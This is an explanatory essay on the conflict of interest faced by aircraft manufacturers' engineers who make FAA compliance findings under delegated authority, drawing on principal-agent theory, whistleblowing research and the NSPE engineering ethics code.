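# Dual loyalty of engineers who make regulatory findings while employed by the manufacturer

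## Who the designated engineers are and whom they answer to

In the United States, an aircraft design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. Each certificate depends on many smaller judgements, such as whether a spar is strong enough, a seat cover resists fire, or the part on the test rig matches the drawing. FAA staff make some of these judgements, but many more are made by designees, who are people or organisations outside the FAA that it authorises to make certain findings or issue certain approvals on its behalf. Many of the engineers who do this work are employed by the manufacturer, which hires, pays, promotes and supervises them, yet they act for the FAA when they sign. They therefore have a dual loyalty, because they owe duties both to their employer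 and to the regulator and the public, and the employer's interests can conflict with those of the other two.

Federal regulators have used designees since the 1920s. By 2004, designees carried out more than 90 percent of the FAA's certification activities, according to *Aviation Safety* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. That figure includes the work of doctors who examine pilots.

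The FAA now delegates much of the authority to whole companies, through a grant called an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Each company carries out the delegated functions through an internal unit. The people who perform these functions, called unit members, are usually company employees. The ODA administrator, also a company employee, runs the unit and answers for it to the FAA. The FAA counted 75 ODA holders in a November 2025 notice in the Federal Register (2025). In July, 74 were active and one was suspended, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Webinar* (2025). Some holders do not build aircraft, since airlines, repair stations and parts makers can also hold an ODA for narrower tasks.

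### Showing and finding

Before a design officially meets a rule, the applicant (the company that wants the certificate) must show that the design complies, and someone acting for the FAA must then make a finding of compliance.

The FAA's *Applicant's Showing of Compliance and Certifying Statement of Compliance* (2011) lets the applicant show compliance by listing every applicable requirement with the means of compliance, such as an analysis, a flight or ground test, or similarity to an existing design, and a reference to the supporting data. At the end of the project, someone who legally represents the company signs a statement that begins "I certify that we have complied with all applicable requirements". Designees and unit members may not sign it because they act for the FAA, and showing compliance is the applicant's duty, not an FAA function. The rules against falsification apply to the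 statement, and the company remains responsible even after a finding in its favour.

A finding is the signed official conclusion that a design or product meets a stated safety requirement. It is acceptable for a manufacturer's stress analysts to hope the wing will pass, because their job is to argue the company's case. The finding itself should be disinterested, but at a company with an ODA, a colleague of those analysts often makes it.

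### One finding, from analysis to signature

Suppose a manufacturer with an ODA designs a new bracket for an airliner's wing, and the airworthiness rules set the loads the bracket must bear.

The FAA first decides which findings to make itself. Under *Order 8100.15B with Chg 3*, the handbook for ODA holders until October 2025, the company notified the agency of the project and recommended which findings FAA staff should make. The FAA team overseeing the company then had to give its reasons for any findings it kept. The Code of Federal Regulations bars unit members from issuing a certificate or other approval until the FAA has made the findings it reserves.

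If the FAA delegates the compliance finding for the bracket to the company, the design team's engineers show that the bracket complies. They calculate the stresses or load a sample on a test rig, then write a report that identifies the drawing, its revision and the relevant rule.

The report goes to a unit member with authority in structures. The detailed instructions for this stage are in the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017), which the agency wrote for individual designees but also offers to engineers in ODA units as guidance. The reviewer must not sign until all the supporting data are available and listed on the form, and he or she understands them. Any number of other engineers may help with the evaluation, but whoever signs is responsible for the result. The reviewer may decline to approve some or all of the data.

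If satisfied, the unit member completes and signs an FAA form. The signature approves only the data for this bracket against this rule, not the aeroplane as a whole. Under the earlier order, a company with a type-certification ODA could manage a whole certification programme and make findings in it, but it could not issue the original type certificate. The FAA makes the final finding when it issues that certificate.

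The FAA has no official procedure for rescinding a form that an individual designee has signed. A designee who discovers a mistake after the certificate is issued has to inform the FAA, which tells the certificate holder. Once a faulty repair is on an aircraft, the only formal way to correct it is an airworthiness directive, a binding FAA order to fix an unsafe condition. Only the FAA can decide whether the fault warrants one.

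The FAA can look again at any of this. In October 2025 it replaced its old handbook with *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025). FAA teams now review project data, approvals, records and the choice of unit members on a schedule that depends on risk, instead of auditing at fixed intervals. The FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) puts the cycle at one to four years, depending on the company's performance and the complexity of its authorisation. Because the teams review only a sample, they may or may not check the bracket.

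In 2016 the FAA changed its earlier order to allow design approvals to rest on the applicant's own showing of compliance instead of specific approvals by unit members. Some designs are therefore approved without a separate signature on the company's showing.

### Who controls a unit member

Since the start of 2022, Title 49 of the U.S. Code has required a company that designs aircraft, engines, propellers or appliances to get the FAA's approval for every new unit member. The company picks the candidate, who may be an employee, a contractor, a consultant or a supplier's employee, and the FAA has 30 days to approve or reject the application. The company may apply again for someone the FAA has rejected. With the FAA's permission, a company that has a safety management system (a formal programme for identifying and controlling risk) may also let a candidate work for up to 30 days while the application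 is pending. If the FAA then rejects the candidate, it must review every decision that person made. The requirement gives the FAA more control than the earlier order, under which it intended to leave the choice to each company after reviewing the company's selections for two years.

| Who… | Company | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| selects the unit member? | Yes: chooses the candidate and applies | In part: approves or rejects |
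| pays? | Yes, directly or through a contractor or supplier | No |
| promotes? | Yes | No |
| supervises? | Yes, day to day, through the ODA administrator | In part: oversees the unit and, at holders of a type-certification ODA, assigns an adviser to each member |
| reviews the work? | Yes: internal audits | Yes: samples it on a risk-based cycle |
| can remove? | Yes: from the unit and from the job | Yes, but only from the unit |

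On paper, the FAA has broad power to remove unit members. It may rescind its approval at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate. The engineer gets notice and can appeal within the agency, but no court can review the decision. However, the FAA controls only the engineer's permission to sign, while the company controls salary and career. An engineer may well keep the job after losing the FAA's approval, but losing the job also ends the authority to sign.

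The FAA (2026) nevertheless describes Boeing's ODA unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". Since July 2026 the unit has again issued the airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aeroplanes. Because Boeing pays the unit's members, "independent" must refer to the chain of command. Several rules are meant to secure this independence. Under the earlier order, the ODA administrator had to report to a manager senior enough to protect the unit from undue influence. The company's senior management had to sign a memorandum promising to perform the delegated work with the care the FAA would use, and the FAA had to end the ODA if new managers refused to sign. Since March 2026, under the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Ethics Training for Unit Members* (2026), unit members and administrators must also take annual ethics training,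 which the company develops and the FAA checks.

In 2004 GAO found that FAA field offices did not consistently follow the agency's own policies for selecting, monitoring and terminating designees. In one region, inspectors were skipping the yearly review of the designees who test pilots. GAO did not find systematic safety problems as a result, but it concluded that the FAA had less assurance than it should about the quality of designees' work.

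### Engineers outside the unit

Not every designated engineer belongs to an ODA unit. The FAA appoints designated engineering representatives (DERs) individually, each for a stated technical field such as structures, engines or acoustics. A company DER works for a manufacturer and may approve data only for that employer. The appointment ends when the engineer leaves the company that requested it. A consultant DER may approve data for any client and keeps the appointment when changing jobs. One person can hold both appointments under separate certificates, in which case the FAA recommends telling the employer.

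The FAA delegates authority to a DER personally, but under an ODA it delegates to the company, which is responsible for what its unit does. An engineer may be both a DER and a unit member but must keep the two kinds of work separate. A company that holds an ODA must generally use its unit where it can, and the FAA expects it to reduce its use of individual designees, because managing one organisation takes the agency less effort than managing many people. This shift also made it possible for engineers to sign for the FAA without having dealt with it much. To qualify as a DER with full authority, an engineer needs experience of working directly with the FAA, but under the earlier order a unit member could substitute experience inside a company that already held delegated authority.

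Consultants depend less on any one company than the other two groups do, but they still have a commercial interest, since a client who needs an approval can choose whom to hire. Company DERs' dependence on their employer extends to lawsuits. DERs are not federal employees and are open to ordinary negligence claims, and the FAA says it cannot protect them from the consequences of their findings. It advises company DERs to ask their employer about indemnity. The employer whose data the engineer may have to reject is therefore also the party most likely to support that engineer in a lawsuit.

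### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA delegates findings because the manufacturer's engineers know the product and the agency has far fewer engineers of its own. In its handbook for DERs, the agency credits designees with state-of-the-art technical knowledge and its own specialists with an understanding of the rules. Delegation frees FAA staff to work on new and complex designs, and manufacturers like it because it shortens the wait for approvals. *2 deadly crashes raise questions about FAA's close ties to Boeing* (Koenig, Krishner and Durbin, 2019) cites figures that an FAA official gave in 2017: 6,000 agency engineers and inspectors oversaw 7,500 designees, and another 4,000 designees worked at FAA-approved companies. Peter Goelz, a former managing director of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, told the reporters that the bureaucracy needed to replace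 the system "simply would be unsustainable". He may be right, but even if the FAA has to delegate, it must still decide how far to trust the designees' findings.

### Pressure, bias and self-review

Todd Curtis, a former Boeing safety engineer, described the system to Koenig and colleagues as a "potential conflict of interest". The phrase is fair, but it covers problems that have different causes and quite possibly different solutions.

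Pressure comes from another person, so it can leave evidence, such as an email, a witness or a complaint. A manager lets the unit member know that the delivery date will not move, or passes over the engineer who held up the last project. The unit member doubts the data and signs anyway, or refuses and suffers for it. Boeing staff have reported pressure in a survey. The FAA forbids anyone to press a DER to approve data that the DER finds non-compliant or has not had time to review, and DERs must report coercion. Congress has gone further for unit members and made it unlawful for supervisors at makers of transport-category aeroplanes to interfere with them.

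An engineer's judgement can be biased without any pressure from a manager. An engineer who has spent fifteen years at the company, likes the people on the design team and wants the aeroplane to succeed may sincerely read an ambiguous test result as a pass. A ban on interference doesn't help, because nobody has interfered, and a yearly course on integrity may do little, because the engineer already believes the judgement is honest. The way to detect this bias is to have someone with no stake in the answer judge the same evidence, and see whether the answers differ.

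Self-review means judging work that one helped to produce. For example, a unit member may advise the design team on how to test a bracket and later have to decide whether the test was adequate. Any mistake in the advice is likely to survive the review, because the same person is checking it with the same assumptions. This is not prevented by the ban on unit members signing the company's certifying statement, which covers only that signature. The regulations also require the company to keep conflicting duties from affecting a unit member's delegated work, but the advising and reviewing roles are closely linked in practice. For instance, a DER may help a manufacturer with the analysis needed to classify a design change as major or minor, acting as the applicant's representative rather than the FAA's.

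The three problems depend to different degrees on who pays the engineer. If the FAA paid the unit member to work at the same desk, the manager would lose most of the leverage. Some of the bias would probably go too, though friendships and fifteen years of shared assumptions would remain. The self-review would be just as bad, because an engineer who helped plan the test is in a poor position to judge it.

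## Theory: what incentive models predict for an agent with two principals

For half a century, economists have modeled what happens when one person works for another and knows more about the work. These models are most useful for understanding pressure on engineers, because nearly all of them describe an agent who knows the truth and chooses whether to act on it. An engineer who sincerely misreads an ambiguous test result makes no such choice, so changing the rewards may not change the finding.

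### The agency problem

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principals) engage someone else (the agent) to perform a service and give the agent some power to decide. If each side pursues its own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can spend money on monitoring, which they define to include budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observing the agent. The agent can spend money on bonding, meaning guarantees of good behaviour. The agent's decisions will usually still differ somewhat from what the principal would have wanted, and they call the cost of this difference the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the residual loss.

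For a delegated finding, the FAA's review of a sample of a unit's records counts as monitoring. The company's internal audits, and its senior managers' signed promise to work with the same care as the FAA, count as bonding. The residual loss is the harm from faulty findings that still get through. The theory does not suggest that this loss should be zero, since past some point another audit costs more than the harm it prevents. A handful of bad findings is therefore weak evidence against delegation. It would be more useful to know whether one more dollar of FAA sampling prevents more than a dollar of harm.

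### Two principals

A unit member's position is harder, because the company and the FAA both have a stake in the same signature. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) models several principals who try to influence one agent. Each principal independently announces what it will pay for each possible outcome. The principals can all see the outcome, but not what the agent did. The agent cares only about the total payment, so one principal's rewards can cancel another's penalties. If a manager's favour is worth $10,000 to an engineer who signs a doubtful finding, and the expected FAA penalty is $4,000, the engineer gains a net $6,000 by signing.

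Each principal can also undo what the others have offered and put its own scheme in its place. The offers settle only when no principal wants to do so. Take two principals, and write q₁ and q₂ for what an outcome is worth to each, y₁ for what the first offers the agent if that outcome occurs, and y for the total the agent receives. Leaving aside a fixed fee, one set of offers that neither wants to change is

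y₁ = (q₁ − q₂ + y) / 2

with the second principal's offer as its mirror image. Subtracting y₁ from q₁ leaves the first principal with (q₁ + q₂ − y) / 2, which is half the joint value of the outcome after paying the agent. The second is left with the same amount, so both want the same total.

That balance depends on each principal being able to reward and punish the agent in proportion to its stake. When an engineer reviews a wing, the public's stake includes the passengers' lives, so the FAA would have to vary its rewards and penalties with the harm to passengers. But the FAA controls little more than the engineer's permission to sign, so the engineer's combined incentives lean much further towards the company than they would in the model.

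Bernheim and Whinston also show that divided control makes things worse in exactly the cases where a single principal, unable to observe the agent's work, could not obtain the ideal action at the ideal cost. Reading a stress report is probably such a case, because it is hard for anyone to observe how carefully an engineer does it. Merging the principals would remove the extra loss. Bernheim and Whinston treat quarrelling shareholders as one principal because a formal procedure lets them decide managers' pay collectively. The company and the FAA have no such procedure for a unit member's pay.

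### Paying for silence

Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion has a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. The agent is either very productive or not, and knows which. A productive agent gains by passing as an unproductive one, since the principal then expects less for the same money. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the agent's productivity and sometimes sees nothing. The supervisor cannot forge proof but can hide it by claiming to have seen nothing, and a productive agent will pay the supervisor to do so.

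The principal's answer is to reward the supervisor for producing the proof. If s is the reward and T is the most the agent would pay to keep the proof hidden, honest reporting requires

s > T

A principal who cannot afford s can try to lower T, either by making concealment less valuable to the agent or by making the secret payment harder to deliver.

Applied to an ODA, the model treats the FAA as the principal, the unit member as the supervisor and the company as the party under supervision. The FAA would then have to offer the engineer more for reporting a fault than the company would pay for silence, which looks almost impossible. If a reported fault would hold up deliveries at a cost of $10 million (an invented figure), the company would in principle pay anything up to that amount, and no agency could promise an engineer more each time. The company also needs no secret payment, because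 it already pays the engineer, and a promotion that rewards silence looks like any other promotion. The ban on interference with unit members is meant to stop the company from using pay and promotion this way, rather than to outbid it.

More recent theory points the same way. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) models experts who evaluate one another's work. It leaves collusion out of the main analysis but discusses it separately. If the experts can only talk to one another, a simple change to the contract might be enough to prevent collusion, such as a penalty for evaluations that follow the evaluated person's own information too closely. If they can also pay one another, the principal may have to give evaluators incentives so strong that the largest possible bribe would not sway them.

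Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, finds that the possibility of collusion does not raise the principal's costs when a supervisor who monitors effort reports "hard" information, meaning evidence that others can verify. A bracket that cracked on the test rig is hard information. An opinion that the analysis covers every way the bracket might fail is much softer, and such opinions make up a good deal of a unit member's work.

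Collusion also doesn't have to involve hiding anything. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to the case in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. They find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision takes little effort and is likely to turn something up. Reviewing a complex flight-control analysis takes a lot of effort and may reveal nothing. A reviewer who stops asking for inconvenient data leaves no suppressed report for an auditor to find, and may never have explicitly agreed to anything.

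### Measured schedules and unmeasured care

Ordinary pay can distort findings even if nobody wants to buy silence. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay fixed wages when they could pay for results. Their starting point is an agent with one task, for whom the best rate of performance pay is

α = B′ / (1 + r C″ σ²)

Here α is the pay for each unit of measured performance, B′ is the value to the employer of a little more effort, r is the agent's aversion to risk, C″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome for the agent, and σ² is the variance of the random error in the measurement. If B′ is 1, α is 0.8 when r C″ σ² is 0.25, and 0.2 when it is 4. Incentives should be weaker when measurement is noisier or the agent is more risk-averse, because the employer has to compensate the agent for bearing the risk.

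Used on its own, this formula leads to a bad recommendation for unit members. It is easy to measure whether a finding is on time, so σ² is near zero. That puts α close to B′, which implies that the company should pay for punctuality at nearly the full rate.

The advice changes once the agent has a second task that nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's own example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores and who neglects curiosity and creative thinking. Call the schedule task 1 and care in findings task 2. The top line of the formula becomes

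B₁ − B₂ (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of the two tasks, C₁₂ measures how much effort on one raises the cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how steeply the cost of care rises. In a working day of fixed length C₁₂ is positive, so the more care is worth, the less the employer should pay for speed. The best rate can even fall below zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that when work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. They assume that the agent can divide attention freely and will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Under that wage, the agent doesn't mind how the time is divided and will follow instructions. Any reward for the measured task pulls all the attention towards it, which makes the work worthless.

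Two other results are that employers should group tasks so that one worker has the easily measured ones and another has the rest, and that they should restrict side activities most tightly where the main work is hardest to measure. By this reasoning, a unit member should have no delivery targets, and someone else should be responsible for the schedule. The federal rule on conflicting duties provides some of this separation.

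The theorem describes the contract that suits the employer, and an employer will weaken its incentives for speed only if it values careful findings itself. A company that sees little harm in a slightly careless review has a smaller B₂ than the public has, so it will pay more for speed than the public would want. Even without a bonus, engineers have a strong incentive to hurry if fast reviewers are more likely to become managers.

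### A fault that only one engineer has seen

The figures in this example are invented. An engineer in an ODA unit notices a fault that nobody else has seen. Reporting it would cost the engineer $30,000 in career prospects. Staying silent would cost $200,000 if the fault came to light and someone traced it back to the engineer, and there is a 5% chance of that. The expected cost of silence is therefore $10,000, which is $20,000 less than the cost of reporting.

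There are two ways to fix this. The FAA could raise the chance of discovery above 15%, which would put the expected cost of silence above $30,000, or someone could cut the career cost below $10,000. The two can also be combined. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the career cost has only to fall below $20,000. This is the usual reasoning about deterrence, in which a penalty counts in proportion to the chance of getting caught. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* extended it to people who report their own conduct to the authorities.

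So far the engineer cares only about money. Let m be the sum that the engineer would give up to avoid staying silent about a known fault. With K for the career cost, p for the chance of discovery and D for the loss on discovery, the engineer reports if

K < pD + m

| Chance of discovery | Expected cost of silence | Conscience (m) needed when reporting costs $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10,000 | more than $20,000 |
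| 10% | $20,000 | more than $10,000 |
| 15% | $30,000 | anything above zero |
| 20% | $40,000 | none |

Conscience and enforcement can thus substitute for each other, but neither is fixed. The company nominates its own unit members, and managers who prefer colleagues who are easy to work with may end up choosing people with a low m, whom the FAA then has to notice and reject.

Doubt and delay both make silence more attractive. If the engineer is only half sure that the fault is real, the expected cost of silence falls to $5,000, while reporting may annoy the manager just as much. The chance of discovery would have to reach 30% for money alone to favour reporting. Faults in aircraft can also take years to show. If discovery comes after ten years and the engineer discounts the future at 5% a year, the $200,000 loss is worth about $123,000 today, and the threshold rises from 15% to about 24%.

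### Inside knowledge against independence

The arguments so far favor taking findings away from employees, but someone else would then have to make them. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The FAA holds the formal authority over a certificate, but an engineer who is the only person to have worked through the data holds much of the real authority. In the paper's model, giving an agent more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control.

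Suppose, again with invented figures, that insiders spot 90% of the faults in a design. Outsiders know the product less well and spot 60%, but they have little reason to hide anything and report 98% of what they spot, or 58.8% of all faults (0.60 × 0.98). Insiders match that if they report about 65% of what they spot (58.8/90). If they report 80%, the FAA hears of 72% of all faults and should prefer the insiders, even though they withhold one in five of the faults they spot.

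This is the best argument for delegation, and it doesn't assume that insiders are unbiased. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, similarly concludes, more generally, that a principal does better to let a better-informed agent decide than to ask that agent for advice, so long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher describe the trade-off as one between losing information when agents with other aims give advice and losing control when they decide. The FAA would face this trade-off if it took back every finding, because its staff would still depend on the manufacturer's engineers for the drawings, the analysis and most of the test data.

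Dessein also finds that keeping a right of veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is a poor reason to stop FAA review, because Dessein's agent picks from a range of possible decisions and the two sides disagree about which one is best. A compliance finding is either yes or no, and wrongly finding that a design complies can kill people.

The 65% threshold treats all faults alike, but an insider's temptation to stay silent grows with what a report would cost the company. Suppose one fault in ten would force an expensive redesign, and insiders report 95% of the cheap faults they spot but only 30% of the expensive ones. They would then report about 80% of all the faults in the design, well above the outsiders' rate, but only 27% of the expensive ones, against the outsiders' 58.8%. A unit could therefore have an excellent average record and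 still fail in the few cases where the finding matters most to the company. If the expensive faults are also the dangerous ones, the FAA should delegate routine findings and itself make the ones on which a whole programme's schedule depends.

The FAA could also use both groups by having outsiders re-examine a random sample of insiders' findings, a practice called back-checking. This would catch some of the faults insiders missed and raise the chance of discovery in the earlier example. With a 5% chance of discovery from other causes, outsiders who report 58.8% of faults would have to check about 18% of findings to bring the total to 15%. Back-checking works only if the FAA can tell a fault that an engineer concealed from one the engineer honestly overlooked. Even good insiders miss 10% of faults, so punishing both alike would drive careful people out of the job.

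### Repeated dealings, crashes and norms

The simple models describe a single decision, but a unit member signs findings for years. If each silence carries a 5% chance of discovery, an engineer who stays silent ten times has a 40% chance of being found out at least once. That cumulative risk ought to encourage honesty, but if the career can be lost only once, each further silence adds less risk. The tenth adds about 3 percentage points, because there is already a fair chance that one of the first nine will end the career. An engineer who has concealed a few faults thus has less reason than a newcomer to report the next one.

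Long relationships also make collusion easier. A manager who hints at a future promotion can't be sued for breaking the promise, so an engineer who dealt with the manager only once should ignore the hint. Over fifteen years, though, the engineer learns whether the company keeps its word. A long relationship can also encourage honesty, since managers may stop pressing an engineer who has refused often enough. Theory doesn't settle which effect is larger.

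Defenders of delegation reply that the company has good reason to want honest findings. A statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website quotes FAA managers as saying that "companies would never cut safety corners" for fear of risking the company. It lists Volkswagen, General Motors, British Petroleum and Boeing as counterexamples. These cases show that the fear is sometimes not enough, but not how often, because companies whose caution prevented a disaster do not make the news.

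The managers have a point. If a crash would ruin the company, its owners should want K in the example to be negative, meaning a bonus for the engineer who finds the fault. Jensen and Meckling give one reason this may not happen. They call the firm a legal fiction that connects many people's contracts, and warn against treating it as a person with intentions. The unit member has to face a programme manager whose bonus depends on this year's deliveries and who may have moved on before any crash.

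Even a far-sighted company would take too much risk, because others bear part of the harm. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* argues that a company is more likely to withhold information when it can pass the costs of looser regulation on to others. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash that would cost the company $6 billion and everyone else another $6 billion. Fixing it would cost the company $10 million in delay. The company's expected loss from the fault is $6 million, so it would leave the fault unfixed, even though the total expected loss is $12 million.

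DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, find much the same of industry bodies that police their own members for fraud. A body that serves its members investigates less often than customers would like. When the government threatens to step in, the body investigates more, but only enough to keep the government out. Van Koten (2021), in *Self-regulation and governmental oversight*, concludes from a related model that the government may have to oversee both the members and the body if the body cannot commit to a policy. Laboratory experiments supported the core of that model. The parallel with an ODA holder is loose, because an ODA holder is a single company and airlines are harder to fool than small investors. Still, it suggests that a company's internal audits will be stricter when the FAA is watching closely.

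Professional norms may make the engineer's payoffs irrelevant. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experiments and found that people lie surprisingly little when a lie would earn them money, even when the stakes are raised 500-fold. Further experiments in the paper suggest that people want both to be honest and to look honest. This is good evidence that m is above zero for most people. It is weaker evidence of how large m is for a unit member, whose lie might be not asking a question, and whose colleagues might prefer that lie.

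Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, shows when such a motive is indispensable. In one example, two laboratories each hold one blood sample from an athlete and report in turn. The second laboratory can report anything, because no sample remains to contradict it. Its report need not reflect the truth, so it gives the first laboratory no reason to be honest either. Strulovici proves that the same problem arises with any bounded supply of evidence that investigators use up, however large, whatever rewards the system offers. Only investigators who care about the truth itself can solve it. When the evidence lasts, as a mathematical proof does, rewards can work, because the system can pay investigators whose reports later checks confirm and penalise those whose reports later checks contradict.

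Some of a unit member's evidence can be checked later, and some is hard or impossible to check. Anyone can rerun a stress calculation twenty years later. An inspection inside a wing is much harder to repeat once workers have sealed it, and a part that broke in a test can't be broken again. Incentives and back-checks should therefore help most with calculations. For inspections that nobody can repeat, the FAA depends much more on the inspector's conscience, or on sending two people to look at the same time. An engineer's professional duties in such cases are more a matter of ethics than of incentives.

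### Which predictions anyone can check

The prediction that people speak up more when they have less to lose has good support outside aviation. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in US unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Employees then filed more safety complaints with the regulator, and the regulator found more violations, so the extra complaints were not baseless. The effect was concentrated at firms where retaliation seemed more likely. According to an abstract for the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by an estimated 36.9%.

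Actual legal protection also seems to make workplaces safer. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) studied US states that forbade employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or for claiming injury compensation. Injuries fell substantially, and the new protections explain 14% of the fall in the fatal injury rate between 1979 and 1994. Other employees can sometimes complain to a regulator in confidence, but the employer knows when a unit member refuses to sign.

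Paying people to report wrongdoing can also work. The False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the US government share in the money it recovers. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied what happened after court decisions made these rewards larger. More people sued, regulators investigated for longer, and the government joined a larger share of the cases, which suggests that the additional claims were serious. But this kind of reward has no obvious equivalent when an engineer reports a weak bracket before anyone has lost anything.

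Payoffs do not fully explain why employees stay silent. According to Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, employees also hold back because they doubt that the regulator will investigate. In the example, this doubt would lower m, since an engineer gains little peace of mind from a report that changes nothing.

An experiment can directly test how discovery affects honesty, as one did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The FAA's own records would be a poor substitute because it schedules reviews partly according to each company's performance. If it reviews some companies more often and finds more faults there, poor performance may have prompted the extra reviews. If the FAA chose some of its extra reviews at random, it could separate the effect of the reviews from the reasons for them. *Monitoring Hierarchies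 in Knowledge Production* gives a reason to keep the selection secret. When people know who will check whom, they drift towards familiar, easily monitored tasks, and confidential random assignment reduces this.

The multitask prediction is also testable in principle. Researchers could compare the error rates of units with and without delivery targets for their members, provided that someone independent counted the errors. They could also measure the rates that the second example sets at 90% and 60%, by giving insiders and outsiders the same drawings and reports with known mistakes planted in them and counting what each group finds. Sussek, in a University of Chicago dissertation, notes that outsiders such as auditors and regulators probably uncover only a small share of corporate misconduct, while employees learn of it in their daily work. That supports the direction of the gap but not its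 size, and misconduct differs from a design fault. Planted faults would reveal little about reporting rates, because no manager's bonus depends on a mistake that everyone knows is artificial.

Some of the numbers in the first example can be measured. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, traced the careers, finances and social lives of up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, and a similar study of designees could replace the invented $30,000 with an estimate. The 5% chance of discovery is harder to measure, since nobody can count the faults that never came to light. The value of conscience, m, may be the hardest. A modeller can always choose an m large enough to explain why an engineer reported a fault at great personal sacrifice, or small enough to explain why one stayed silent. Unless someone measures m separately, the conscience term can't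 predict what an engineer will do.

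## Ethical argument: what the engineer owes the employer and the public

Incentive models can predict when an engineer will keep quiet about a fault, but they don't show whether that silence is wrong. Engineers have partly answered that question in their professional codes. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US association, publishes one of the best known.

### Two duties in one code

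Two of the six canons that open NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* give a unit member competing duties. Engineers must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and they must act for each employer or client "as faithful agents or trustees".

Because the duty to the public is "paramount", it overrides the duty to the employer when the two conflict. The duty to the employer is also narrower than it sounds, because a faithful agent does not have to obey every instruction. Under the code, engineers must tell an employer when they believe a project will fail, and may approve only documents that conform to the applicable standards. If someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. If the employer insists that they sign plans that do not conform, they must notify the authorities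 and withdraw from the project. The duty of confidentiality does not apply where the law or the code requires disclosure. A unit member who knows that a bracket is too weak therefore has a clear duty to say so, even if it causes trouble at work.

The code gives less help to an engineer who only suspects that the bracket is too weak. "Paramount" can't mean removing every risk at any cost, because no aeroplane could meet that standard. *The Boeing 737 MAX* (Herkert, Borenstein and Miller, 2020) examines the ethics of the two crashes that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. It accepts that engineers may consider cost and schedule, since they always work with limited time and money. It also points out that professional codes are often not legally enforceable. Most engineers in large US corporations fall under an "industry exemption" and need no professional registration, so a state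 licensing board has little power over them.

### Deciding on one's own organisation's work

One NSPE rule nearly describes the unit member's position. It bars engineers who are members, advisers or employees of a governmental or quasi-governmental body from taking part in decisions about services that they or their organisations provide. An engineer on a town's planning board, for example, must not vote on a bridge that his or her own firm designed.

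The rule, read literally, probably does not cover ODA unit members. The FAA does not employ them or appoint them to a board, and an aircraft design is not obviously a "service". Another NSPE rule entitles engineers in industry to review other engineers' work when their job requires it. But one could call an ODA unit quasi-governmental, since it exists to perform the FAA's functions.

The reason for the rule applies in full under either reading, because the planning-board engineer and the unit member both use public authority to judge work in which their own firm has a stake. The planning-board engineer faces this conflict only occasionally and can withdraw from the decision, whereas making such judgements is the unit member's whole job. Congress has authorised the arrangement, so an engineer who accepts the role deceives nobody. That shifts some of the responsibility from the engineer to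 the people who designed the system, but it does not make the engineer's judgement more reliable.

### Davis on conflict of interest

Michael Davis, a philosopher of professional ethics, defines conflict of interest without relying on the wording of any code. On his account, a person has a conflict of interest when someone else relies on that person's judgement and the person has an interest that tends to make the judgement less reliable than it would normally be. Judgement here means making decisions that nobody can reach just by following rules. The interest can be a loyalty or a friendship as well as money.

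Nothing in this definition requires the person to be dishonest, or even mistaken. An honest engineer with a conflict is like a gauge that may be reading high. If the FAA knew that unit members overrate the strength of every part by 5%, it could subtract the 5%. The trouble is that nobody knows the size of the error, including the engineer. (Experiments on unconscious bias, which a later section covers, test whether interests really do distort honest judgements.)

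A unit member meets both conditions, because the FAA relies on the engineer's judgement while the company pays the engineer's salary and employs most of the engineer's friends. But the conflict matters only when a finding requires judgement, as many of a unit member's findings do. When the FAA decides which findings to keep for itself, it could therefore consider how much judgement each one requires, as well as its cost to the company.

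On this account, disclosing a conflict of interest prevents deception, because the person relying on the judgement can allow for the conflict or go elsewhere, but it leaves the judgement as unreliable as before.

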